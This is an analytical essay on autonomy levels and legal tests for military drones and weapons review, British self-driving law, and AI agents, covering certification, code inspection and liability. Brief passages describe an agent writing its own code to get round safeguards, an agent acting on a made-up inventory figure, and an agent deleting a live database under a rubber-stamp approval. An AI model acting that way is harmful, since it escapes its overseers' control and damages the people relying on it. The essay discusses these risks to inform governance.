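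A drone flight over empty desert and one over a market town could have the same division of work between human and machine. ALFUS would probably score them differently, because traffic and buildings add to environmental complexity. But the scores would mostly reflect how hard it is for the drone to operate in each place, not how much danger it poses to people on the ground.

All three views also start from a mission that somebody has already chosen. Designers may conclude that a person should do more of the work, but the framework has no step for asking whether the mission should be delegated at all. The Pentagon reviews certain weapons separately, under Directive 3000.09.

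The framework would also make a poor regulatory trigger, because it does not sort systems into classes. Officials can require every programme to work through it, and the Board wanted them to use it when approving designs, but they would need another test to decide which programmes need a stricter review.

### Faster fielding after 2012

Four years later, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), led by Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, went further. The panel concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the Pentagon had to speed up its use immediately, partly because adversaries could easily obtain the same technology. With budgets tight, the panel proposed ten demonstration projects and no major new programmes. It considered department-wide changes, in areas such as testing and acquisition, more urgent than any single programme.

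The 2012 task force treated operators' lack of trust as one obstacle among several, but the 2016 panel made trust the central issue. It wanted engineers to build systems that behave reliably on the missions they were designed for, and it wanted people to be able to tell whether a system in use is still working within its limits, and to act if it isn't. This would help the crew in the convoy example, who need to know when the software has misread the scene. However, a system could meet both requirements while carrying out a mission that nobody should have delegated. The panel said that trust mattered to lawmakers and the American public as well as to operators and commanders, but did not mention the people who live where the drones fly.

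In 2012 the Board advised the armed forces to buy autonomy software separately from vehicles, so that they could upgrade one without replacing the other. Some later projects resemble what it recommended. Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, describes the Air Force's Skyborg programme as an open architecture for autonomous technologies, not an aircraft.

The advice to abandon levels had less effect. The Pentagon still envisaged "gradually reducing the degree of human control" in its roadmap for 2013 to 2038, which Galdorisi (2021) quotes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the analyst Penney recommends the SAE driving levels as a starting point for thinking about military aircraft. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for the drone company Exyn Technologies, proposed another set of levels for drones while admitting that each new attempt since about 2002 had added "more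 straw to the pile". Levels probably survive because they are short. A buyer comparing ten drones can list their levels in one spreadsheet column, but the Board's three views and five trade-offs would not fit.

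## The case for a separate legal test: weapons review and self-driving law

The Defense Science Board's three views help engineers divide work between a drone and its crew. They do not cover whose approval the drone needs, so a programme manager has to look that up in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which contains no numbered levels. Britain's Parliament similarly passed a legal test for self-driving cars in 2024 that does not mention the SAE scale.

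People who favour separate tests think a legal duty should depend on the fact that makes the duty necessary. If the worry about a weapon is that a machine will choose whom to kill, the rule should depend on who chooses the target. Self-driving law should likewise depend on whether anybody has to watch the road, if the worry is that nobody is watching it. An engineering scale may contain the right fact, but it mixes that fact with others, and the engineers who maintain the scale may revise it for reasons unrelated to the law.

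### Who selects the target

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in 2012. The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

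*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, describes these as three levels of autonomy. That is a little misleading, because operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, not a level below them. Adding a stop button doesn't move a weapon into a lower class, though it can help it qualify for an exemption.

The Pentagon's definition treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person picks the target, however sophisticated the weapon is. Such a weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, decide when to fire, and steer itself to the point of impact. The Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself in its attack, could keep chasing a selected target after losing its data link, but it was still semi-autonomous because a person had picked the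 target. Israel's older Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s without anyone choosing the radar, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous.

### The flow chart

Suppose the Army proposes a new armed system. Officials using the 2023 flow chart first check whether an earlier senior approval covers it, or whether the Army intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. If either is true, the system goes through the ordinary acquisition process. If not, they check it against three exemptions.

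Two of these exemptions are for operator-supervised weapons that attack objects, not people. One covers the defence of bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The other covers the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The remaining exemption is for weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

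A weapon that fits none of these descriptions needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. If they refuse, the Army may not develop or field it.

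| Proposed system | Result under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator has selected | No senior review |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles fired at a crewed ship | No senior review |
| The same gun, also meant to fire at people by itself | Senior review |
| Drone that finds and attacks radars by itself | Senior review |
| Approved autonomous drone, substantially changed to hunt a new kind of target | New senior review |
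| Program that attacks computer networks by itself | Outside the directive |

The flow chart covers more than autonomy. Two guns with identical software can get different results if one fires only at missiles and the other also fires at people, a difference that Sheridan and Verplank's scale doesn't record. The chart also distinguishes attack from defence. These distinctions are the best evidence for writing a test specifically for the legal duty, because the drafters could include any facts they thought relevant to the decision.

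Their choices still let some dangerous weapons skip the senior review. A supervised defensive gun, for example, could kill hundreds of people if it mistook an airliner for an incoming missile. The exemption is based on the assumption that slow human decisions endanger a crew under missile attack more than fast automatic ones endanger bystanders. That is probably true at sea during a war but less obviously true for a base beside a civilian airport, and the flow chart treats both places alike.

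The directive still requires exempt weapons to go through realistic testing and a legal review, and officials must document the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding. It does not cover some systems at all, including cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A measure catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of such a waiver, giving its reason and expected duration.

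The review covers matters that the Defense Science Board's framework left out. Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to "non-targets", which would include the men clearing a drain by the convoy route. They check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. Before fielding, they also look for evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

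None of this amounts to a ban. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the earlier version did not require a "human in the loop" and never used the phrase. The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which nobody has formally defined. American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level varies with the circumstances. It is unclear how much the review restrains anyone. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, a Pentagon official confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered it in full.

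The definitions also use different criteria. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Some weapons meet both definitions. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company markets it as supervised by an operator. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator ultimately decides whether to attack. If the Pentagon intended to use the drone only in that way, it would skip the senior review under the flow chart.

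Only a software setting or a standing order might separate such a drone from one that needs approval. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without permission. The exemption therefore depends on commanders obeying that rule even when the radio link fails and the enemy is close.

### A tank formation that scatters

The boundary between the classes depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's example is a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft has spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

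Just Security's article treats the repeated word "particular" as a hint that broad targets such as "any armored vehicle" would not qualify. The directive's glossary explicitly excludes a general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, from its definition of a specific target group. A swarm that reacts to the scattering by attacking any tank within the search area is therefore selecting its own targets, even if a commander drew the area on a map. If the Army intended this behavior, the swarm should have gone to senior review.

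If a swarm had followed each tank from the moment the operator chose the formation, it would be much easier to argue that the swarm was carrying out the operator's decision. The hard case is in between, when the drones arrive to find an empty road and six tanks in a nearby wood, and their software calculates that these are probably six of the original ten. The tanks might instead belong to another enemy unit, or to the brigade's own side.

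For munitions that lock on to a target after launch, the directive relies on tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. It sets no minimum probability or time limit. Twenty minutes is a long time for a formation under threat to stay together, so officials reviewing the swarm could reasonably disagree about how to classify it.

The cautious design would ask the operator for further input or break off the attack. The directive already requires weapons to do one or the other if they cannot complete an engagement within the limits their commander intended. But the swarm may have no radio link, since jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy. It could then only break off, which would waste the attack.

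Officials also have to decide long before the battle whether a weapon needs review. They base that decision on its intended use, so they would have to ask the designers what the swarm does when its targets move. Designers might therefore have to seek approval only if they had planned for the tanks to scatter. If the drones attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation was responsible.

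### Software that chooses targets earlier

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator approves each target, regardless of how the target reached the operator's screen. Suppose a program searches drone video and intercepted calls and gives an officer a ranked list of 80 buildings. The officer approves each one after a few seconds, and missiles fly to the coordinates. The missiles are semi-autonomous because a person selected every building, and they would be in the same class if the officer had spent a day investigating each one.

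This test therefore does not show the risk that people will approve whatever the software proposes. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do tasks such as "cuing potential targets to operators". If the program is separate from the weapon, it may not come under the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Whoever uses the missiles still has a general duty to exercise human judgment, but no senior official has to review how the list came about.

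CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that this leaves out the most important part of modern war. By its figures, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Software called Delta gathers information from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors and helps coordinate the attacks. In March 2026 the Pentagon made a formal programme of the Maven Smart System, which was built for intelligence and targeting. CSIS expects such software eventually to select targets and direct weapons without a person in between. It wants the Pentagon to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can do this, whether it runs inside a munition or on a command post's computers.

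This would close one gap. If a command program picks a target and orders a simple missile to hit it, officials could no longer look only at the missile and find nothing autonomous about it. The existing definition arguably covers this case already, since it concerns what a system does rather than what it is made of, but saying so explicitly would prevent disputes.

It would not help with the officer and the 80 buildings, because a person still intervenes before the missiles fly. Elsewhere CSIS describes the scope more broadly, as any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would cover the list, but it could also cover software that decides which unit gets ammunition. Officials who want to review targeting software without reviewing every supply program would need to ask something that a test based on selecting and engaging doesn't cover, perhaps how much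 time and independent information the approving officer has.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), where he accuses previous administrations of imposing "undue bureaucracy" and makes it policy to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The policy also requires military AI to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. The memorandum does not identify the senior review as an unnecessary barrier, and the Pentagon could comply by clarifying the definitions or by removing much of the review.

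A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the short deadline. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he feared hastily fielded weapons could cause friendly fire or harm civilians, and that an enemy might deliberately trigger such accidents. He also asked what protections the revised policy would provide when forces act on AI targeting recommendations.

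The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update on time or what it changed, so the 2023 definitions and exemptions described above may no longer be in force.

That uncertainty is an argument for putting the review into law. The Pentagon writes the directive that restrains it, and a president can order a rewrite in three months. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the existing review a legal requirement. The draft would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

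The committee supported these weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two Democrats. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work as expected, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If few people remained to do the testing, a legal duty to test would have less effect.

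The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its policy while considering many of the same issues, but left more of the detail to the department. Liang judged the Senate text's prospects uncertain, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong guardrails in the final bill. Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December 2026.

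International rules are further away. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and in 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments had not agreed on a ban by July 2026, partly, according to Just Security, because they disagreed over how to define the weapons. In November 2026 they decided to start work on rules. The drafters will have to decide which weapons the rules cover, and the scattered tanks will make that as hard for them as for the Pentagon.

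### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 concerns a different duty. It settles when responsibility for a self-driving car's bad driving passes from the person in the driving seat to someone else.

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its makers designed or adapted it to travel autonomously using a particular feature, and if it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment in the vehicle controls its movement and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The test can be limited to certain places and conditions, so a feature might pass for motorways but not for towns.

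Hashimi's Tesla would fail the British test while he has to watch the road, even if it never made a mistake. A driverless vehicle that someone drives with a joystick from an operations centre would also fail, because an individual is controlling it. On these points the Act and the SAE levels mostly agree. They differ on a feature that its maker designed for Level 4 but that drives dangerously. It is still Level 4, because J3016 does not measure performance, but it fails the Act's test.

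The test came from a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend legal reforms. Their joint report *Automated Vehicles* (2022) treated self-driving as a legal category, not a technical one. The SAE levels were useful to engineers, but the Commissions had to decide when it would be fair to stop holding the person in the driving seat responsible for the driving.

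Under J3016, the person in a Level 3 car is expected to notice a burst tyre even if no alert sounds. The Commissions did not think the law should rely on someone to notice trouble after telling them they need not watch. Under their approach, the person must respond to a clear request to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand, and the vehicle must cope safely if they do not. J3016 does not require Level 3 features to do this, so some could pass the British test and others could not.

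Who decides matters as much as the definition. A manufacturer assigns the SAE level of its own vehicles, but in Britain the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving. It must apply safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". A company is responsible for how the authorised vehicle drives, and faces fines or loss of the authorisation if the vehicle falls short. It can also be a crime to withhold safety information or give false information.

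A driver who switches on an authorised feature becomes a "user-in-charge" and is no longer guilty of an offence, such as speeding, caused by how the car drives itself. The user must still have insurance and make sure that children wear seat belts. The protection ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns.

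A 2018 Act deals with compensation separately. The insurer pays people the vehicle injures while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. An injured cyclist does not have to prove a software error to be paid.

This division of responsibility is neat, but courts have had little chance to test it. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Lawyers may still argue about whether someone glancing at the road was "monitoring" it, or about what counts as acceptably safe.

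### Levels for scope, evidence for approval

The United Nations driving regulation of June 2026 and China's mandatory standard of August 2026 combine the two approaches. Both use Levels 3 and 4 to define which vehicles they cover, but a vehicle's level is not enough to get it approved. The UN regulation also requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, which is an organised argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. China relies on its inspectors' checks.

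This combination weakens the strictest form of the case for separate tests. Lawmakers can use a level to decide which vehicles a rule covers, provided they then ask for the evidence that the level leaves out. They cannot safely treat the maker's choice of level as proof that nobody needs to watch the road. Britain went further than the others because its test also decides who is guilty of speeding, and a disagreement over one burst tyre can matter to that decision.

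### The cost of another definition

Every separate test adds another meaning to words that people already confuse, and J3016 was meant to prevent that confusion. A manufacturer may call its traffic-jam feature Level 3 everywhere, but the feature may count as "autonomous" in one American state and not as "self-driving" in Britain. A driver could be free to read email on one side of a border and commit an offence by doing so on the other. The manufacturer has to prepare separate evidence for each regulator, and a court may hear experts use the same word in different senses.

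Weapons have the same problem, since people use "autonomous weapon" for everything from a supervised missile defence to a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and Just Security cites the dispute as a reason for clearer definitions. A company, a senator and a general could all oppose "fully autonomous weapons" and still disagree about whether the tank-hunting swarm is one.

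A shared scale would not remove the differences that matter most to the car's driver, though. Two countries could both recognise the feature as Level 3 and still disagree about whether she may read email, because that depends on how much risk each will accept. Under the British test, she can at least simply check whether the government has authorised the feature. The Act also lets ministers reserve certain words for authorised vehicles and makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could make people think the car drives itself. A company need not seek authorisation, but its customers then remain the drivers and its advertisements have to reflect that.

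This reply is much weaker for weapons. DefenseScoop says the Pentagon discloses little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. A British motorist should be able to find out whether a car has passed the legal test, but someone living near a battlefield cannot find out whether the drone overhead went through senior review, qualified for an exemption, or received a waiver.

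## The case for grading AI agents by how much they act alone

An AI agent uses a language model to choose steps towards a goal someone has set and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code interpreter.

In Britain the government must authorise a car as self-driving before its driver may stop watching the road, but nobody authorises AI agents in this way. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several scales for grading agents that could fill part of this gap. The researchers hope that developers, courts and regulators will use an agent's level to decide how closely to watch it, or who pays for the damage it does. The scales measure different things, but they share the premise that an agent needs more governance when a person is less involved.

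### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what its user has to do. They illustrate all five levels with the same agent, which can browse the web, run code and write documents. At each level, the user asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

At Level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports when she asks, and completes lines of code as she analyses a dataset. At Level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She gives the agent the reading and does the data analysis herself, and she can take over the agent's share at any time.

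At Level 3 she is a consultant. The agent does the work and asks her which literature to explore further. She can comment, pause it or request changes, but she may have no way to take control. At Level 4 she is an approver. The agent picks its own sources, datasets and report format, and contacts her only when it needs something like a password or reaches an action she marked in advance as needing approval. At Level 5 she is an observer who receives a finished report. She can read a log of the agent's activity, but her only control is an emergency off-switch.

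Feng and colleagues can treat autonomy as a design decision because the model and its tools are the same at every level. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised.

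The right level on this scale depends on the task and the user. Level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and people who want to practise a skill, while Level 4 suits jobs with many small decisions, where mistakes have minor consequences. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in closed environments and for material so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

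Users would probably benefit from such a description. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people were mistaken about when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do on its own. A description such as "You will approve its purchases but not its searches" would have resolved both problems, and a shared set of levels would let different companies describe their agents in the same words.

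### Certificates that cap the level

Feng and colleagues would also use the levels to limit an agent's granted autonomy, meaning how much it may do without asking a person. They propose an autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of prompts and set of tools, in a particular environment. A third party would issue the certificate to the developer. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company. Other developers, and other agents, could look up the certificate before working with the agent.

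To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. This resembles the safety case that carmakers must present under the United Nations regulation, but it covers the agent's autonomy rather than its safety. The certifier would run private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent got a new tool or environment, for example if an agent that edits documents became able to change a database.

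The certifier also needs a way to measure the level. Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI is available to help while the agent attempts a set of tasks. In the first round the agent gets no help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is Level 5. Otherwise the helper approves and rejects actions, as a Level 4 user would, then gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. Placing an agent at Level 1 could take five rounds, although testers may start at the level they expect.

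This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed rather than how much it does alone. An agent that never consults anyone and fails half its tasks would fail the first round, so the testers would not place it at Level 5, even though its users cannot step in. The developer's autonomy case might reveal this, but a certifier who relied on the test alone could give a reassuring label to an agent that is unsupervised and incompetent.

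### Reading the code instead

Cihon and colleagues assess an agent by reading the code that connects the language model to its tools and its user. They don't run the agent, so the assessment costs less and can't cause an accident. They piloted the method on ten applications that used AutoGen, a popular open-source toolkit for agents. Raters scored each application as lower, middle or higher on two attributes of impact (actions and environment) and three of oversight: how the agents in a system coordinate, how often they consult a person, and what a person can see of their work.

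How much an agent acts alone is sometimes easy to check. AutoGen's setting for human input, for example, can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "never" doesn't wait for a person once it has started.

The applications were fairly unrestrained. The raters found that eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, seven had access to both the internet and the computer they ran on, and seven never consulted the user. The raters' agreement across all the attributes was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, which the researchers describe as substantial.

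The application GPT-Academic received the highest autonomy scores for actions and environment but the lowest for human involvement, because it always consults its user. A scale based only on the user's role would put it among the least autonomous agents, although it can run any code on an internet-connected machine.

Code inspection can also be misleading. An agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply, and a person may be talking to one agent while several others work out of sight. Feng and colleagues object that inspecting code cannot capture how users and agents interact, so it cannot settle what role the user has. That is fair, but inspection can at least find an agent that never asks the user for input, which their own test might miss.

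### The driving scale, adapted

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) starts from the SAE levels of driving automation and replaces the driver with a "principal", usually the person or people the agent works for.

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Only what the principal dictates | Directs everything |
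| A.1, restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent outside those circumstances |
| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

The taxonomy adds three more scales to autonomy. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals an agent must balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and the four scores together make up an agent's profile.

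A Waymo car scores 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess with tools such as a browser, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3 on the same measures. The car acts more independently and can hurt people directly, but it only drives. The language model can work in many fields, so a regulator can't assume that the next user will give it the same job as the last. New tools can also give the same model a very different profile, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reassessing agents regularly as developers deploy them in new ways.

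Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's categories of environment fit cars better than software. A "simulated" environment is a closed world such as a game. In a "mediated" one, the agent affects the world only through people, and in a "physical" one it handles material objects. An agent that pays invoices through a bank's software fits none of these categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat Claude's environment as mainly mediated but acknowledge that it can act more directly through computer operations. They say the efficacy scale needs refining, and this gap would be a good place to start because many office agents work this way.

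They are more definite about oversight, and think its strength should "directly correspond to the agent's level of independence". An A.1 agent may need only periodic review, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it.

### Who pays for the damage

Suppose an agent books a hall for the wrong month, and the owner keeps the deposit. *Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, proposed levels to help courts decide who should bear such losses. The European think tank Interface published a longer version, *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, in 2025. Its five levels account for the range of tasks an agent handles, who decides when and how it acts, and its access to outside systems.

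The principle is that liability should follow control. At Levels 1 to 3 the user is largely in charge, so the user would usually be liable for harm. At Levels 4 and 5 responsibility would move towards the developers, including whoever built the model and whoever connected it to its tools. At Level 5 lawmakers might consider strict liability, under which an injured person would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The brief is less clear about Level 3, where its summary has responsibility already starting to shift.

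British vehicle law supports the principle better than the five steps. Interface describes the Automated Vehicles Act as using levels of autonomy, but the Act has a single self-driving test, and responsibility shifts when a vehicle that has passed it is driving itself. Interface acknowledges that no government authorises agents as Britain does self-driving vehicles, so users must take more care in choosing an agent. It also warns against applying the principle mechanically, because people might carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents if they thought they would not be held liable. It wants both users and developers to keep some liability.

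American law is developing in a way that doesn't depend on autonomy levels. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) predicts that courts and regulators will generally hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible for what it does. A recent California law bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm. The agent's level would not matter to the owner of the hall, though the user and the developer might still argue about it.

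### The argument against the top level

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should not build agents at the highest level of autonomy. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, grade an agent by how much the model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

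They examined what agents might do for or against 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. They found that autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but concluded that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control. The last step, to an agent that writes its own code, matters most for security. On the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could get round a safeguard or open breaches its developers never foresaw.

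Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against these harms. Its supporters reply that fully autonomous agents could help explain human intelligence, or that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over any such system.

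Their case rests on a review of products, surveys and earlier research, not on measured rates of harm. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the mistake by checking other warning systems. The false alarm is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that writes and runs code to tidy a spreadsheet, because the danger in 1980 came largely from the missiles' destructive power.

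It is also unclear which agents the ban would cover. The paper's table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the highest level, which could include GPT-Academic, even though it consults its user at every step. Elsewhere the paper refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt an agent confined to a sealed-off test computer. The second definition is more sensible, but it makes the ban depend on an agent's constraints, which the five levels do not record.

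### What governments have adopted

Singapore has come closest to officially adopting agent levels. Its digital minister launched a framework for companies in January 2026, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It cites Feng and colleagues' essay but leaves out the essay's consultant role. It describes four degrees of human involvement, in which a person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps, or just observe.

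None of the four degrees creates a legal duty. Companies comply voluntarily, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, and they remain legally accountable for their agents whichever degree they choose. Some companies attach their own duties to an agent's level. One of IMDA's case studies describes the drug company MSD, which sorts agents into five levels based on factors such as permissions and human oversight. Lower levels get a light review, middle levels get an impact assessment, and higher levels go to the company's technical architects. Under MSD's own rules, an employee who builds an agent may well have to wait for approval because of its level.

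In March 2026, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, published a foresight paper. It has a five-level spectrum from a reactive tool to an actor that needs little human input, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. A foresight paper can indicate how regulators are thinking, but it is not binding.

The European Union's AI Act does not number levels of autonomy. Its definition of an AI system covers everything from agents that need confirmation for each action to fully autonomous ones, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The Act's requirements for an agent depend on what people use it for and in what setting, as Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* points out. The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so an employer can't expect to avoid its rules just by having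 a recruiter approve each of the agent's decisions.

China issued a national policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026), a trade newsletter, reports that the policy provides for classification and filing in sensitive sectors. According to that brief account, whether these measures apply depends on the sector, not on how much the agent does alone.

Researchers have been quicker to use a level as a cut-off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, includes only systems that reach Feng and colleagues' Level 2. In practice, its compilers check whether an agent can reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. This tests the agent's ability, so even researchers who adopt the user-role scale have found ability easier to check than the user's role.

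### Does less involvement mean more need for governance?

If nothing else changes, an agent is riskier when it acts more on its own. If an agent that orders stock no longer needs approval, it can act on a made-up inventory figure and fill a warehouse with unwanted goods before anyone notices. Agents also work too fast for a supervisor to catch every mistake as it happens.

However, regulators have to compare agents that differ in many ways besides autonomy. IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, and lists autonomy among the factors that affect likelihood. The scope of an agent's actions and whether they can be reversed affect impact. Suppose a scheduling agent works alone and makes a $20 mistake in one run out of 100. A payments agent asks for approval first, and a $1 million mistake gets past its approver once in 10,000 runs. The expected loss is 20 cents a run for the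 scheduler and $100 a run for the payments agent, but a rule based on autonomy alone would send the inspector to the scheduler.

An agent's autonomy level could still be a useful shortcut for judging risk if the most independent agents also tended to have the most dangerous powers. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which proposes five levels of permitted autonomy for organisations, assumes something like this when it says that reversibility decreases as autonomy increases. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* ties reversibility to the action instead. This is right for any single action, since approving an email doesn't make it possible to unsend it.

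In well-run companies, the shortcut may even get risk backwards. Dayos, a software company in another of IMDA's case studies, lets an agent handle password resets by itself but keeps it away from security changes. It gives the agent the most freedom where mistakes are easiest to undo. If other companies are as careful, their most autonomous agents will often be their least dangerous, and a trigger set at a high level of autonomy would mostly catch low-risk tasks such as password resets.

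Some scales also build competence into their higher levels. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, manage files and run commands on a computer by themselves, but places them at only Level 2 of Mirsky's six-level scale because they cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. A Level 3 agent recognises this and hands control to a person. Moving up a level would probably make these agents safer, so a regulator who used Mirsky's levels and reserved the strictest rules for the top would be lenient with agents that can't reliably tell when they need help.

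### One approved action

The strongest objection to the user-role levels is that they don't measure how much damage a single approval could cause. For example, an agent that asks before every step might propose to delete an old copy of a customer database but select the live one by mistake. The user, who has already approved 40 harmless requests that afternoon, approves this one too. The agent's low level is still accurate, because a person was involved throughout.

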